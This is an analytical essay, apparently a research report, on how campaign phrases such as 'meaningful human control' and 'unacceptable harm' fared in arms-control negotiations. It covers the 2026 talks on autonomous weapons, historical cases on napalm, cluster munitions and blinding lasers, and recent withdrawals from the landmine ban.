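Türkiye joined the consensus on stated conditions. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She listed six paragraphs in which she said "must" reflected only states' existing duties. Paragraph 36 was not among them, though she said the list was incomplete. Türkiye also maintained that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

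Its point about constant control addressed a demand campaigners had not made. Article 36 had written in 2017 that it was not asking for "absolute control", since armies already accept some uncertainty about what their weapons will do.

At the meeting a week later, Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control" for themselves and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia had accepted the central words of the campaign's phrase while rejecting the idea that other governments should have any say in what they mean. Article 36, by contrast, had wanted states to agree on the content and was willing to let them choose another adjective.

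This was easy because the GGE's report recommended only that the November review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Türkiye called such qualifiers essential to its consent.

### A large vote and a small mandate

In October, supporters of a treaty tried to use the report to start negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, proposed 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, as Løvold reported. Six days later, 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons.

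The vote could not bind the CCW, and on 21 November the conference settled for a mandate covering 2027 and 2028 that left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

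The September statements had shown that the participants agreed little on the purpose of a further mandate. Austria thought more deliberation would solve nothing. Panama suggested that a repeat of the old mandate would deserve no more than five days of meetings. India wanted the group to keep deliberating and to compare how states were carrying out the agreed elements at home. The United States wanted a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, and suggested separate subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. All of these countries had joined the consensus on the same text a week earlier.

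### Two meanings of "control"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "control". It can mean power over the machine, such as the ability to steer it, confine it or switch it off. It can also mean how an armed force directs its operations through planning, orders, legal advice and supervision, as in "command and control".

Each meaning causes problems on its own. Requiring a person to control the weapon until it strikes would rule out many ordinary weapons, such as unguided shells, which nobody can recall once fired. Requiring only a sound process would let a well-run army use nearly any weapon, including the munition on its six-hour mission, as long as the right officer formally approved it.

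The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who studied how air forces choose their targets, argued in 2019 that the debate paid too little attention to that process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud never sees the target and relies on analysts, planners and lawyers who worked on it beforehand. The pilot alone has little control over what the bomb will hit, but the organisation has a good deal. On this view, campaigners looked for control in one person at one moment, although modern armies spread it over many people and several days.

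This is a fair criticism of the phrase as people often use it, but less so of Article 36's own papers. Two of its four elements, information and accountability, depend mostly on the organisation, and Article 36 also asked about testing and training. It argued that this process must lead to an informed judgement about a particular attack. The pilot's bomb meets that test if people chose and checked the target shortly beforehand. An autonomous weapon that picks its own target hours later may not, even if many people worked on the plan.

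The diplomatic texts contain both meanings. In the December 2025 draft, the first measure for ensuring human control was to operate the weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control", and another was to be able to deactivate them in time. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed some similar measures, but told the GGE that responsibility and accountability were possible only with meaningful human control over the weapons themselves. Italy said in September that the agreed text referred to human judgement and control "exercised directly or indirectly". That wording would allow control through the organisation alone.

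### Was "control" the wrong thing to ask for?

The United States has long argued that control matters only as a means to judgement. In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, it gave the example of an operator who controls every function of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgement, approving each strike by reflex when the system recommends it. Conversely, an automated weapon might carry out a commander's considered decision more accurately than a person could by hand.

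Article 36 had used almost the same example two years earlier to show that pressing a button is not real control. The two sides therefore agree that the operator's role is inadequate but disagree about what to call the missing part. The group replied that control is how a person's judgement reaches the machine, so it makes sense to examine that link. The dispute is about more than words, though, because someone can exercise judgement once, at the start, while control suggests something that lasts. The commander on the long mission may have used excellent judgement at launch but have no control later.

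People who want stricter rules raise a different objection, that a weapon can be under close human control and still target people. In its August paper, the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or approach, or whose target profile represents people. It found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, as well as soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. It also expected police forces and armed groups to acquire them. A rule on control does not imply such a ban, and the September report did not contain one. Some campaigners also consider reducing people to data wrong in itself, and a demand for better control does not address that objection.

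### The uses of a vague phrase

The most common complaint is that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replied that every alternative is just as vague until states define the control they have in mind, and suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because governments had not invented it. This was a good answer to people who wanted another adjective, but it is less convincing against the American complaint of 2025 that states would agree to the same words with different meanings and discover the problem later.

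Others have seen the vagueness as an advantage. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that an imprecise standard helped to attract broad support and could adapt to new technology. But she thought it needed a minimum meaning drawn from existing humanitarian law, or it might weaken the protections civilians already had. In September 2026, Türkiye and several other delegations stressed that the text changed nothing in existing law. That may offer some protection against this danger, but it also means the text adds less to the law.

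The vagueness did keep governments talking. The CCW's members have worked on the subject for 13 years, through a war between two of them, and in September 2026 all 128 could accept a report on it. China, Russia and the United States would almost certainly have blocked a precise rule on control much earlier. But it is hard to credit Article 36's phrase with this, because the British government was already talking about human control, and the Pentagon about human judgement, before the talks began. Governments would probably have found some broad expression for the human role without it.

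The more specific contribution was to make delegations discuss areas, time limits, target types and the means of switching a weapon off. Delegations could not stay vague on these points, and states removed some of them in the last week. The American delegate, whose government had rejected the combination of human judgement and control in 2025, praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as a critical advance. The United States may have changed its position during the talks, but the new word order suggests that the text changed at least as much.

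## Why do some campaign phrases enter negotiations while others do not?

Parts of the phrase "meaningful human control" reached official drafts. Most campaign phrases do not get that far, and many harmful weapons never attract a campaign. Researchers who study only finished treaties miss these failures and probably give slogans too much credit. They would learn more by comparing weapons that did similar harm but fared differently.

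### Who decides what becomes a campaign

Charli Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014) is the main study of why campaigners take up some problems and ignore others. Carpenter used surveys, focus groups and an analysis of campaign websites, and concluded that a few large organisations at the centre of each network act as gatekeepers. They judge a proposed cause partly on its merits and partly on how it connects to the people, organisations and causes they already work with.

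In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues report on focus groups in which practitioners named five influences on whether an organisation takes up a cause: who proposes it, which organisation is considering it, the wider politics, the nature of the problem, and relations within the network. When the practitioners discussed actual candidate causes, they kept returning to the last two.

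Among other examples, World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* examines why Human Rights Watch paid so little attention to autonomous weapons for years, although people were lobbying it to act. Once it took the lead in 2012, other groups that had avoided the issue quickly joined. The same groups chose to campaign against a weapon that did not yet exist rather than depleted uranium ammunition, which people already blamed for illness in conflict zones.

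Another political scientist, Clifford Bob, argued that local movements compete for a few patrons abroad and reshape their causes to suit them. In his best-known case, the Ogoni people of Nigeria won little foreign help while they presented themselves mainly as a neglected minority, but much more when they stressed the pollution from Shell's oil wells. If Bob is right, a phrase often has to appeal to other campaigners before any diplomat hears it.

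A gatekeeper's support does not guarantee interest, however. Carpenter attended a youth seminar at a cluster munitions meeting in Oslo, with workshops on nuclear, explosive and incendiary weapons. By her account in Duck of Minerva's *Observations from Day One of 3MSP-CMC*, incendiary weapons had the most factors favoring success, including the backing of Human Rights Watch and an existing treaty, but their workshop drew the fewest people. One seminar proves little, but 40 years earlier napalm, an incendiary weapon, had been among the most hated weapons in the world.

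### Napalm and the bomb that few people noticed

When governments negotiated the CCW between 1978 and 1980, both napalm and cluster bombs were on the agenda. Protocol III restricted incendiary weapons, but no protocol dealt with cluster bombs. Neither weapon was obsolete, since American forces had used both on a huge scale in Vietnam, and the same diplomats discussed both in the same meetings. Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, argues that the different outcomes were due to salience, the amount of attention an issue gets.

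One researcher searched the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* from 1945 to 1980 and found 3,245 relevant passages on napalm and 445 on cluster bombs. Reports of protests and other campaigning were 14 times as common for napalm as for cluster bombs. In UN General Assembly debates, the count was 288 for napalm and 14 for cluster bombs.

The order of events matters to her argument. During the Korean War, daily military bulletins mentioned napalm for about a year before anyone in the two papers condemned its users. Then, in March 1952, the *Guardian* published a detailed description of a person burned by napalm. Churches and women's groups protested, and by the Vietnam War readers already knew the word. Attention therefore came before campaigning, although campaigners later added to it.

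People criticised napalm and cluster bombs in similar terms, as indiscriminate and as killers of children. Cluster bombs fit existing law no worse than napalm did. References to international humanitarian law made up 68 per cent of the legal and moral references for cluster bombs and 56 per cent for napalm. But people discussing napalm spoke of fire and burns, which anyone can imagine. Diplomats at the time called cluster bombs "anti-personnel fragmentation weapons", a name that gives little idea of what they do to a person.

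Seven states, led by Sweden, at first sought bans on both cluster bombs and napalm. The cluster bomb proposal met resistance, and the group became less committed to it at a conference in Lugano in 1976. By 1979 only Mexico was still pressing for it. On napalm, delegates believed the public expected a result, and they could cite General Assembly resolutions and reports by the UN secretary-general. In the last days of the negotiations the United States gave way, and the Soviet Union followed.

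Rosert's search terms, such as "cluster bomb" and "fragmentation bomb", would have missed nicknames like "pineapple" and "guava" bombs, so she may have undercounted mentions of cluster bombs. Including the nicknames would be unlikely to close a sevenfold gap with napalm, though. A more serious problem is that napalm had become a symbol of the unpopular Vietnam War, so some of the attention to it was really about the war.

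All this attention produced a modest rule. Protocol III forbids attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons and limits the use of these weapons near civilians, but it leaves armies free to use them against soldiers in the open. The protocol does not contain the word "napalm". It covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, which leaves out many white phosphorus shells because armies buy them to make smoke. The word "primarily" later caused trouble over mines as well. The rule may also have helped to delay a norm against cluster munitions. PRIF's *Permissive Effects of International Norms* describes Rosert's doctoral research, which tested whether the norms against incendiary weapons and mines had this effect.

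### A ban in the Pentagon's words

Cluster bombs had victims but little publicity, while blinding lasers had no victims and no publicity when Sweden and Switzerland raised them at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Most governments thought the lasers were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives an inside account of what followed. Doswald-Beck was an ICRC lawyer, so she had a stake in the story.

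The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on what lasers do to the eye and on the argument that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. In 1994 it published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas. The brochure linked the new cause to the taboo on chemical weapons, as the mine campaign also did.

Sweden insisted on discussing lasers at the CCW's 1995 review conference, where most governments wanted to discuss only mines. That spring a Chinese company advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet saying it would "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. With the US Army also about to buy a rifle-mounted laser, officials could no longer dismiss the problem as distant. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American systems in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the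 defence secretary in July. On 1 September the Pentagon, the only open opponent of a protocol, changed its policy. The conference adopted the ban on blinding lasers on 13 October, before any army had used such a weapon in battle.

The ICRC had proposed the sentence "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have covered any weapon. Several governments would accept only a ban on lasers, and the United States called "method of warfare" ambiguous. The final text bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness "to unenhanced vision", the same wording as the Pentagon's September announcement.

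France understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with another use. The ICRC persuaded the drafters to state that blinding need only be "one of their combat functions". The campaign did not get its own phrase into the protocol, but it closed a large loophole in the American one. The protocol lets armies keep lasers that measure distance or attack optical equipment, as long as they take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people. Human Rights Watch had warned that the Pentagon's policy might leave many kinds of blinding laser unrestricted.

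### When doctors tried to measure suffering

The laser ban is based on a rule against weapons that cause "superfluous injury" or "unnecessary suffering". Treaties have included this rule since 1899, but governments have never agreed how to tell which weapons it covers. In 1997 the ICRC proposed using medical data to decide, in a project it called SIrUS, after the initials of the legal phrase.

Its experts drew on military medical records and the ICRC's own database of 26,636 wounds to establish what ordinary bullets and shells do. These kill no more than about 22 per cent of the people they hit before they reach hospital, and 5 per cent of those who get there. The experts then treated as suspect any weapon whose design regularly did worse. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol*, lists the four tests. A weapon would fail if it caused:

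- a specific disease, abnormal state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- more than 25 per cent deaths in the field, or more than 5 per cent in hospital;
- wounds of the worst grade on the Red Cross scale;
- injuries with no well-recognised and proven treatment.

The World Medical Association endorsed the project in 1998, but governments did not. McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed new weapons, reports that the main objection at an expert meeting in January 2001 was that the tests measured injury but ignored what an army gained by inflicting it, without which nobody can decide whether suffering is unnecessary. For example, a missile that usually kills most of a tank's crew would fail the second test, although few people think it unlawful to destroy a tank.

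The objection was a fair criticism of the four tests but a less fair one of the ICRC's later proposals. By 1999 the ICRC was asking governments to weigh a weapon's military usefulness against these effects and to consider whether a lawful alternative would suffice.

Another objection probably mattered more. In *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*, Parks (2001) accused the ICRC of trying to "wrest responsibility" for judging weapons from governments. Parks was a US Army lawyer speaking to an arms industry audience, and he was openly pleased that the project had failed. But his complaint explains why an imprecise rule suited states. Under a rule that bans only "unnecessary suffering", each government judges its own weapons, but numerical limits would let any surgeon with good hospital records challenge that judgment.

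Coupland had led the project, but he, Daoust and Ishoey concede in *New wars, new weapons* (2002) that the experts did not broadly accept its specific proposals. All the experts agreed, however, that states should carry out legal reviews of new weapons, as Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The ICRC later published *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* to help governments set up review procedures. Doctors' measurements did not redefine the phrase, and the World Medical Association withdrew its resolution in 2008.

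### Bombs in towns

A looser approach worked better for explosive weapons. In 2009 Richard Moyes, then at Landmine Action, argued for treating bombs, shells and rockets as one category because they all kill by blast and fragments and do predictable harm in towns. Campaigners and the ICRC later asked armies to avoid using explosive weapons with "wide area effects" in populated areas.

Ireland led talks on the subject outside the CCW, and in November 2022 more than 80 states, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed a political declaration in Dublin. Its title contains the words "explosive weapons in populated areas", so the campaign's category had reached level three. But the central commitment is to adopt policies such as "restricting or refraining as appropriate from" using these weapons where civilian harm may be expected. "As appropriate" leaves the decision to each army.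 The declaration is not legally binding and does not require any state to give up a weapon.

### "Killer robots" and "digital dehumanisation"

Human Rights Watch used the phrase "killer robots" in the subtitle of its 2012 report on autonomous weapons, and in 2013 the new international coalition made it part of its name. In an article for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter say campaigners use it to draw public attention to a complex issue, and that the media have adopted it. In the UN, the subject is called "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", as Rosert and Sauer point out in *How not to stop the killer robots* (2020).

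Campaigners do not seem to have expected "killer robots" to enter official texts. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum that urged CCW delegates to copy the ban on blinding lasers, uses the phrase in its title, but its recommendations call for a protocol "banning fully autonomous weapons". The slogan was meant for journalists and the duller term for lawyers, so the slogan's absence from the official texts is not much of a failure.

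Rosert and Sauer doubted the comparison with lasers. A blinding laser is a device with a specific purpose, whereas an army can add autonomy to almost any weapon. Diplomats could ban blinding lasers and leave other lasers legal in two short articles, but no similar line separates a "killer robot" from a missile that finds its own way to a ship.

"Digital dehumanisation", a newer phrase from the coalition Stop Killer Robots, means reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. It covers police and welfare software as well as weapons. It also expresses a moral objection that "control" leaves out, since even a perfectly supervised machine could select a person for matching a pattern.

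The phrase seems to have stayed close to level one. None of the GGE's successive formulas for the human role contains anything like it, and Panama complained that the September 2026 report did not mention ethics. The ICRC's request for a ban on weapons whose target profile represents people is the nearest equivalent in the talks, and the ban would achieve part of the same aim in terms that a military lawyer can apply. Adopting the broader phrase would mean condemning practices in policing and welfare that delegates to a weapons convention have no mandate to discuss.

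### Do labels change minds?

The early evidence comes from a dispute between two American political scientists, Michael Horowitz and Charli Carpenter. Horowitz accepted Carpenter's finding that most of the public opposed autonomous weapons in principle, but he thought the opposition depended on context. In his survey experiment, support rose among respondents who read that the weapons were more necessary, in various senses, as he explains in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016).

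Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that his scenarios all favoured the weapons. A researcher could just as easily have described machines that malfunctioned and slaughtered civilians. She preferred neutral questions that let people explain their answers. Her method is better for finding out what people think before anyone has argued with them, while his is better for predicting what happens when a defence ministry starts making its case, which is closer to a real negotiation.

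Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or used the phrase "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that people fear the machines rather than the name, though the name seems to affect press coverage. Young and Carpenter's 2018 study, *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?*, found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, since people who already distrust such machines may enjoy those films.

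*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024) reports a newer experiment relevant to "digital dehumanisation". It tested which concerns about autonomous weapons affected the opinions of a large sample of Americans. Opinion depended strongly on whether respondents thought the weapons made more mistakes than human operators. The experiment found only limited evidence that people worried about human dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. If that holds elsewhere, campaigners who rely on dignity have chosen an argument that would still hold if the technology improved, but perhaps not the one that persuades most people.

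All these researchers surveyed Americans, and none tested whether public opinion changed a government's position in the talks.

### Weighing the explanations

| Case | Harm already seen in war | Main sponsor | Forum | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napalm, 1980 | Yes | Sweden and allies | UN conference | Limits on "incendiary weapons" |
| Cluster bombs, 1980 | Yes | Sweden and allies, later Mexico alone | The same conference | Nothing |
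| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No | Sweden and the ICRC | CCW | A ban on using or transferring them |
| Medical tests, 2001 | Yes | ICRC | Expert meetings | Advice on procedure |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Yes | Norway | Willing states | A ban with a narrow exemption |
| Explosive weapons, 2022 | Yes | Ireland | Talks outside the CCW | A non-binding commitment |

Evidence of harm in war was neither necessary nor sufficient for a phrase to enter negotiations. There was none for lasers, and there was plenty for cluster bombs in the 1970s. Harm that people could easily picture, such as a burned child or a line of blinded soldiers, seems to have helped more. Data on the M85 submunition did matter in 2007, but by then governments had already agreed to negotiate and were arguing about exceptions.

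Fit with existing law also does little to explain which phrases entered negotiations, because campaigners could cite IHL in every case. It may still be necessary, which would help to explain the trouble with "digital dehumanisation".

Vague wording helped the explosive weapons declaration win wide support, and governments preferred the old, vague rule against unnecessary suffering to the ICRC's numerical medical tests. But the protocol on blinding lasers is quite precise, and it passed by consensus. Its precision reassured armies that they could keep their other lasers, while the ICRC's tests would have put at risk weapons that nobody had yet named.

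All the successes had a determined state sponsor, but this is weaker evidence that sponsorship matters than it seems, because sponsors, like Carpenter's gatekeepers, prefer causes that can win. Sweden's group dropped the cluster bomb proposal when it met resistance, so the proposal lost its sponsor partly because it was already failing.

The choice of forum helps explain why efforts to restrict cluster munitions failed in the CCW but succeeded in Dublin, though not why napalm and cluster bombs fared differently in the same talks. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) uses the mine and cluster munition treaties to argue that norms can take off because great powers oppose them, not just despite that opposition. If so, a walkout by Washington would be less of a setback than it seemed.

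The explanation sceptics usually prefer, that the weapons had little military value, is wrong in its simple form because armies valued napalm. It works better as a claim about how much the final wording makes states give up. The United States accepted the napalm, laser and explosive weapons texts, each of which let it keep most of what it wanted. Some of its allies have given up more. Britain had used the M85 cluster submunition in Iraq and defended it in the talks, but agreed in 2008 to ban it.

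## Did the new vocabulary change what states do?

Counting Britain's change of mind about the M85 bomblet as a campaign success involves three separate claims: that the campaign's words changed how diplomats spoke, that they changed what the treaty contained, and that the treaty changed what armies did. A government can stop at any of these stages. Cambodia has never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but it reaffirmed its support for the convention's humanitarian aims on the eve of a review conference in Laos, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Backs Cluster Munitions Convention’s Humanitarian Goals, Laos Hosting of Key Conference* (2026). The claim about conduct is the hardest to assess, since a government may keep a promise only because it never wanted the weapon.

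### Did governments ban only what they could spare?

Sceptics argue that states give up weapons they no longer need. By 1997 most European armies had stopped planning to hold a long front against Soviet tanks, and many of the poorer countries at the Oslo talks wanted mines out of their fields more than they wanted to lay new ones. Governments that still had plans for mines, such as the United States, Russia, China and India, stayed out of the ban. The campaign supplied some of the best evidence for this view. The ICRC's 1996 study found that anti-personnel mines seldom affected the outcome of a war and, if that was right, states gave up little by joining the ban.

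Margarita Petrova argued in a 2010 working paper, *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility*, that a weapon's usefulness can change because officers judge it against the alternatives and the political consequences, and campaigns change both. Once a government has to defend a weapon in public, its officers have a reason to look for substitutes and to ask whether the old doctrine was ever sound. The timing supports her argument, since the ICRC's military experts still defended mines in 1994, the Pentagon still defended cluster munitions in 2004, and few defence ministries called either weapon obsolete before the campaigns began.

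Once a prime minister has decided to sign a treaty, the defence ministry has good reason to say it can manage without the weapon, whatever its officers think. A better test of whether the new vocabulary changed policy is a state that gave up a weapon its army still wanted. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty until 2012 because its defence plans relied on mines. It then joined and destroyed about a million of them, which is hard to explain if mines were obsolete. Finland left the treaty in January 2026, however. Its neighbours' disapproval seems to have outweighed the military case for mines while war looked unlikely, but not after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

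### Stockpiles, use and casualties

The clearest change in conduct is that governments destroyed weapons. According to the United Nations, more than 55 million landmines have been destroyed since the late 1990s. Under the cluster munition convention, 42 states have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that six parties keep live cluster munitions for research and training, and that Germany keeps the most, with 50 munitions and 3,150 submunitions. Armies would have scrapped some of the destroyed weapons anyway, since explosives age and cost money to store, but a government that merely had no current use for a weapon would normally keep some in reserve.

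No party to the cluster munition convention is known to have used, made or transferred the weapons since joining. Much of this record reflects who joined, because governments that expected to use cluster munitions mostly stayed out. Britain's record is more informative, because it used them in 2003 and later fought in Libya, Iraq and Syria without them. The mine treaty's record is worse. The latest Landmine Monitor, summarised in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), found that Ukraine, a party to the treaty, had been using anti-personnel mines, and that Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, which are not parties, had laid new ones.

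The Monitor recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, the highest total since 2020. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that this was 10 per cent more than in 2024. At least 1,955 of the casualties died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). There were about 19 casualties a day, compared with 25 in 1999 and ten in 2014.

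Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty. Syria's figure rose by more than half because people were returning to land that was already mined, and a ban on laying new mines could not have prevented that rise. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, which MAG (2026) calculates is nearly 240 per cent more than in 2024. Of these, 946 were hit in attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar, which are also outside the convention.

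These totals follow the course of wars more closely than the progress of treaties. They show how little the bans protect people whose governments or enemies refuse to join, but they do not show that the bans failed, because the treaties do not bind Myanmar or Russia. Even the good years are hard to credit to the treaty alone, since several wars ended around the time it came into force.

### Restraint by states that never joined

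Campaigners often reply that a ban stigmatises a weapon even for governments outside it. US policy gives this some support. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992. In the summer of 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon announced that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions with a dud rate of no more than 1 per cent. The army then developed a rocket warhead that scatters about 180,000 tungsten fragments instead of bomblets, so nothing is left on the ground to explode later.

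Most of this restraint has since ended. The Pentagon dropped its 2018 deadline in 2017. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), American mine shipments to Ukraine in November and December 2024 seemingly reversed the export moratorium. Israel said in 2020 that its last manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped production, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States. That December the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention, joined only by Russia. The 138 states in favour included 25 that had not joined the convention, according to Handicap International, or 40, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026).

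Türkiye's restraint lasted longer. In February 2026 its delegation told the parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions that it had not used, produced, imported or transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to, according to the convention's *Summary of First informal briefing for 3RC* (2026). In August the US State Department notified Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. One of the private companies involved is Bulgarian, although Bulgaria is a party to the convention and has promised not to assist such transfers.

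The stigma influenced some states outside the treaty for years, but a government can quickly end a voluntary policy. A party to the treaty that wants the weapon back must first notify every other party, explain its reasons and wait six months.

### Five governments leave the Mine Ban Treaty

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and two weeks later Finland's government announced that it intended to leave too. The Finnish parliament approved the exit by 157 to 18. Donmez (2025), in *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*, reported that the three Baltic exits would take effect on 27 December 2025. Finland's followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The treaty had 166 parties before the exits and now has 162, including Lebanon, which has since joined.

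The four ministers said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Their argument did not depend on denying that mines harm the people who live near them. They promised to remain committed to IHL, including the protection of civilians, and Finnish ministers likewise said that Finland would use mines responsibly.

The five governments therefore kept the humanitarian language of 1997, when mines were considered unacceptable whoever laid them, but used it in 2025 to promise that they would lay mines carefully. This was the approach of the 1980 protocol on mines. All five still belong to the amended version of that protocol, so they must make their mines detectable and either fence off the minefields or use mines that disable themselves.

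The five governments that left the mine ban kept its humanitarian language, but this helps the ban less than its supporters might hope. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule if it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming an exception. These governments claimed no exception to the ban. They left it and reaffirmed the duty to spare civilians, which was never in dispute. Their main term, the "security environment", is the one the nuclear powers use to explain why disarmament has to wait.

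Their military argument is worth considering. A small army facing a larger one that lays mines freely might use its own to slow an attack until allies arrive. The mines would be on its own territory, so the government would have to deal with any accidents and would have good reason to keep proper maps. But anti-tank mines were always legal, so by leaving the treaty these states gain only the smaller mines that stop soldiers on foot, including those sent to clear a path for tanks. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, complained in a statement carried by Common Dreams that five states had renounced their obligations "in a matter of months". If these states do lay mines, clearing them could take decades.

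Governments that leave the treaty have already destroyed their old mines, so they must buy or make new ones. The treaty therefore still limits what they can do after they leave, but only until they have restocked.

### Why Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, if a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. The drafters wanted to hold governments to the ban when they would be most tempted to drop it.

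Ukraine announced its withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 29 June 2025, and military analysts said mines could help slow Russian advances, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). Ukraine then told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and its first article applies "under any circumstances".

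Ukraine had the strongest moral case of any party for setting aside the landmine ban, since Russia, which had never accepted the ban, was invading it and laying mines on a huge scale. Ukraine is also the clearest example of the ban failing to restrain a member under pressure. Its government did not dispute the harm mines cause either, which would have been hard to do with so much of its own farmland mined.

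### Cluster munitions for Ukraine

Lithuania was the only one of the five that had also joined the cluster munition convention. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and in March 2025 it became the first state to leave. Laurynas Kasčiūnas, the defence minister at the time of the vote, argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use, an argument that would apply to any treaty banning a weapon.

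The United States never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but it still took care to justify sending the weapons to Ukraine in July 2023. National security adviser Jake Sullivan acknowledged the danger of unexploded bomblets and said the administration had put off the decision for as long as it could. But he said there was also a "massive risk of civilian harm" if Russian troops took more Ukrainian land because Ukraine had run out of shells. Ukraine promised not to fire the munitions into Russia or into cities, and to record where it used them so that it could clear those areas first after the war.

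American officials also said that the shells they were sending had a dud rate of no more than 2.35 per cent, while Russia's failed 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Campaigners had spent years teaching governments to ask how many bomblets fail, and American officials now used the answer to justify a transfer. The 2.35 per cent figure came from American tests, and tests of the M85 had badly understated its failures. When the United States sent mines in 2024, officials gave a similar assurance that the batteries would run down within days or weeks. President Clinton had defended self-destructing mines similarly in 1997.

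Sullivan's main argument was more serious than the one about dud rates, because occupation can kill more civilians than duds do. A total ban does not allow governments to weigh those harms against each other. Its supporters think every government at war will decide that its own emergency justifies an exception, and the transfers are some evidence for this. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* counts at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024. Some of the weapons passed through the territory of at least one party to the convention, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *CMC Statement on Universalization* (2025).

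### What the parties said in Laos

The convention's parties met in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to condemn production, sales and transfers by other countries as well as use.

In July, the Lao presidency circulated a draft declaration, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). In it, the parties would "condemn" use of cluster munitions by anyone, but only "discourage" their production and transfer. They would "deeply regret" Lithuania's withdrawal, though the same sentence described it as an exercise of national sovereignty. The convention allows withdrawal, so the parties could hardly go further than regret. The draft mentioned new transfers without naming the United States.

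By the 2026 draft, "unacceptable harm" also had a settled meaning. In 2007 governments could read the phrase as covering only the worst cluster munitions. The draft stated that all cluster munitions, "without exceptions", are prohibited because they cause such harm, and that the harm outweighs any "perceived military utility". This was the campaigners' reading, though the parties meant cluster munitions as their own treaty defines them.

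The draft is also a small example of how campaign wording gets into official texts. On 1 July Mine Action Review (2026), a project that monitors clearance, asked for a paragraph recalling each party's undertaking never to use, make or keep the weapons. The draft dated 17 July had such a paragraph near the top. But the words came from the convention's first article, by way of a declaration that the mine treaty's parties had already adopted, so the request probably affected the paragraph's placement more than anyone's beliefs.

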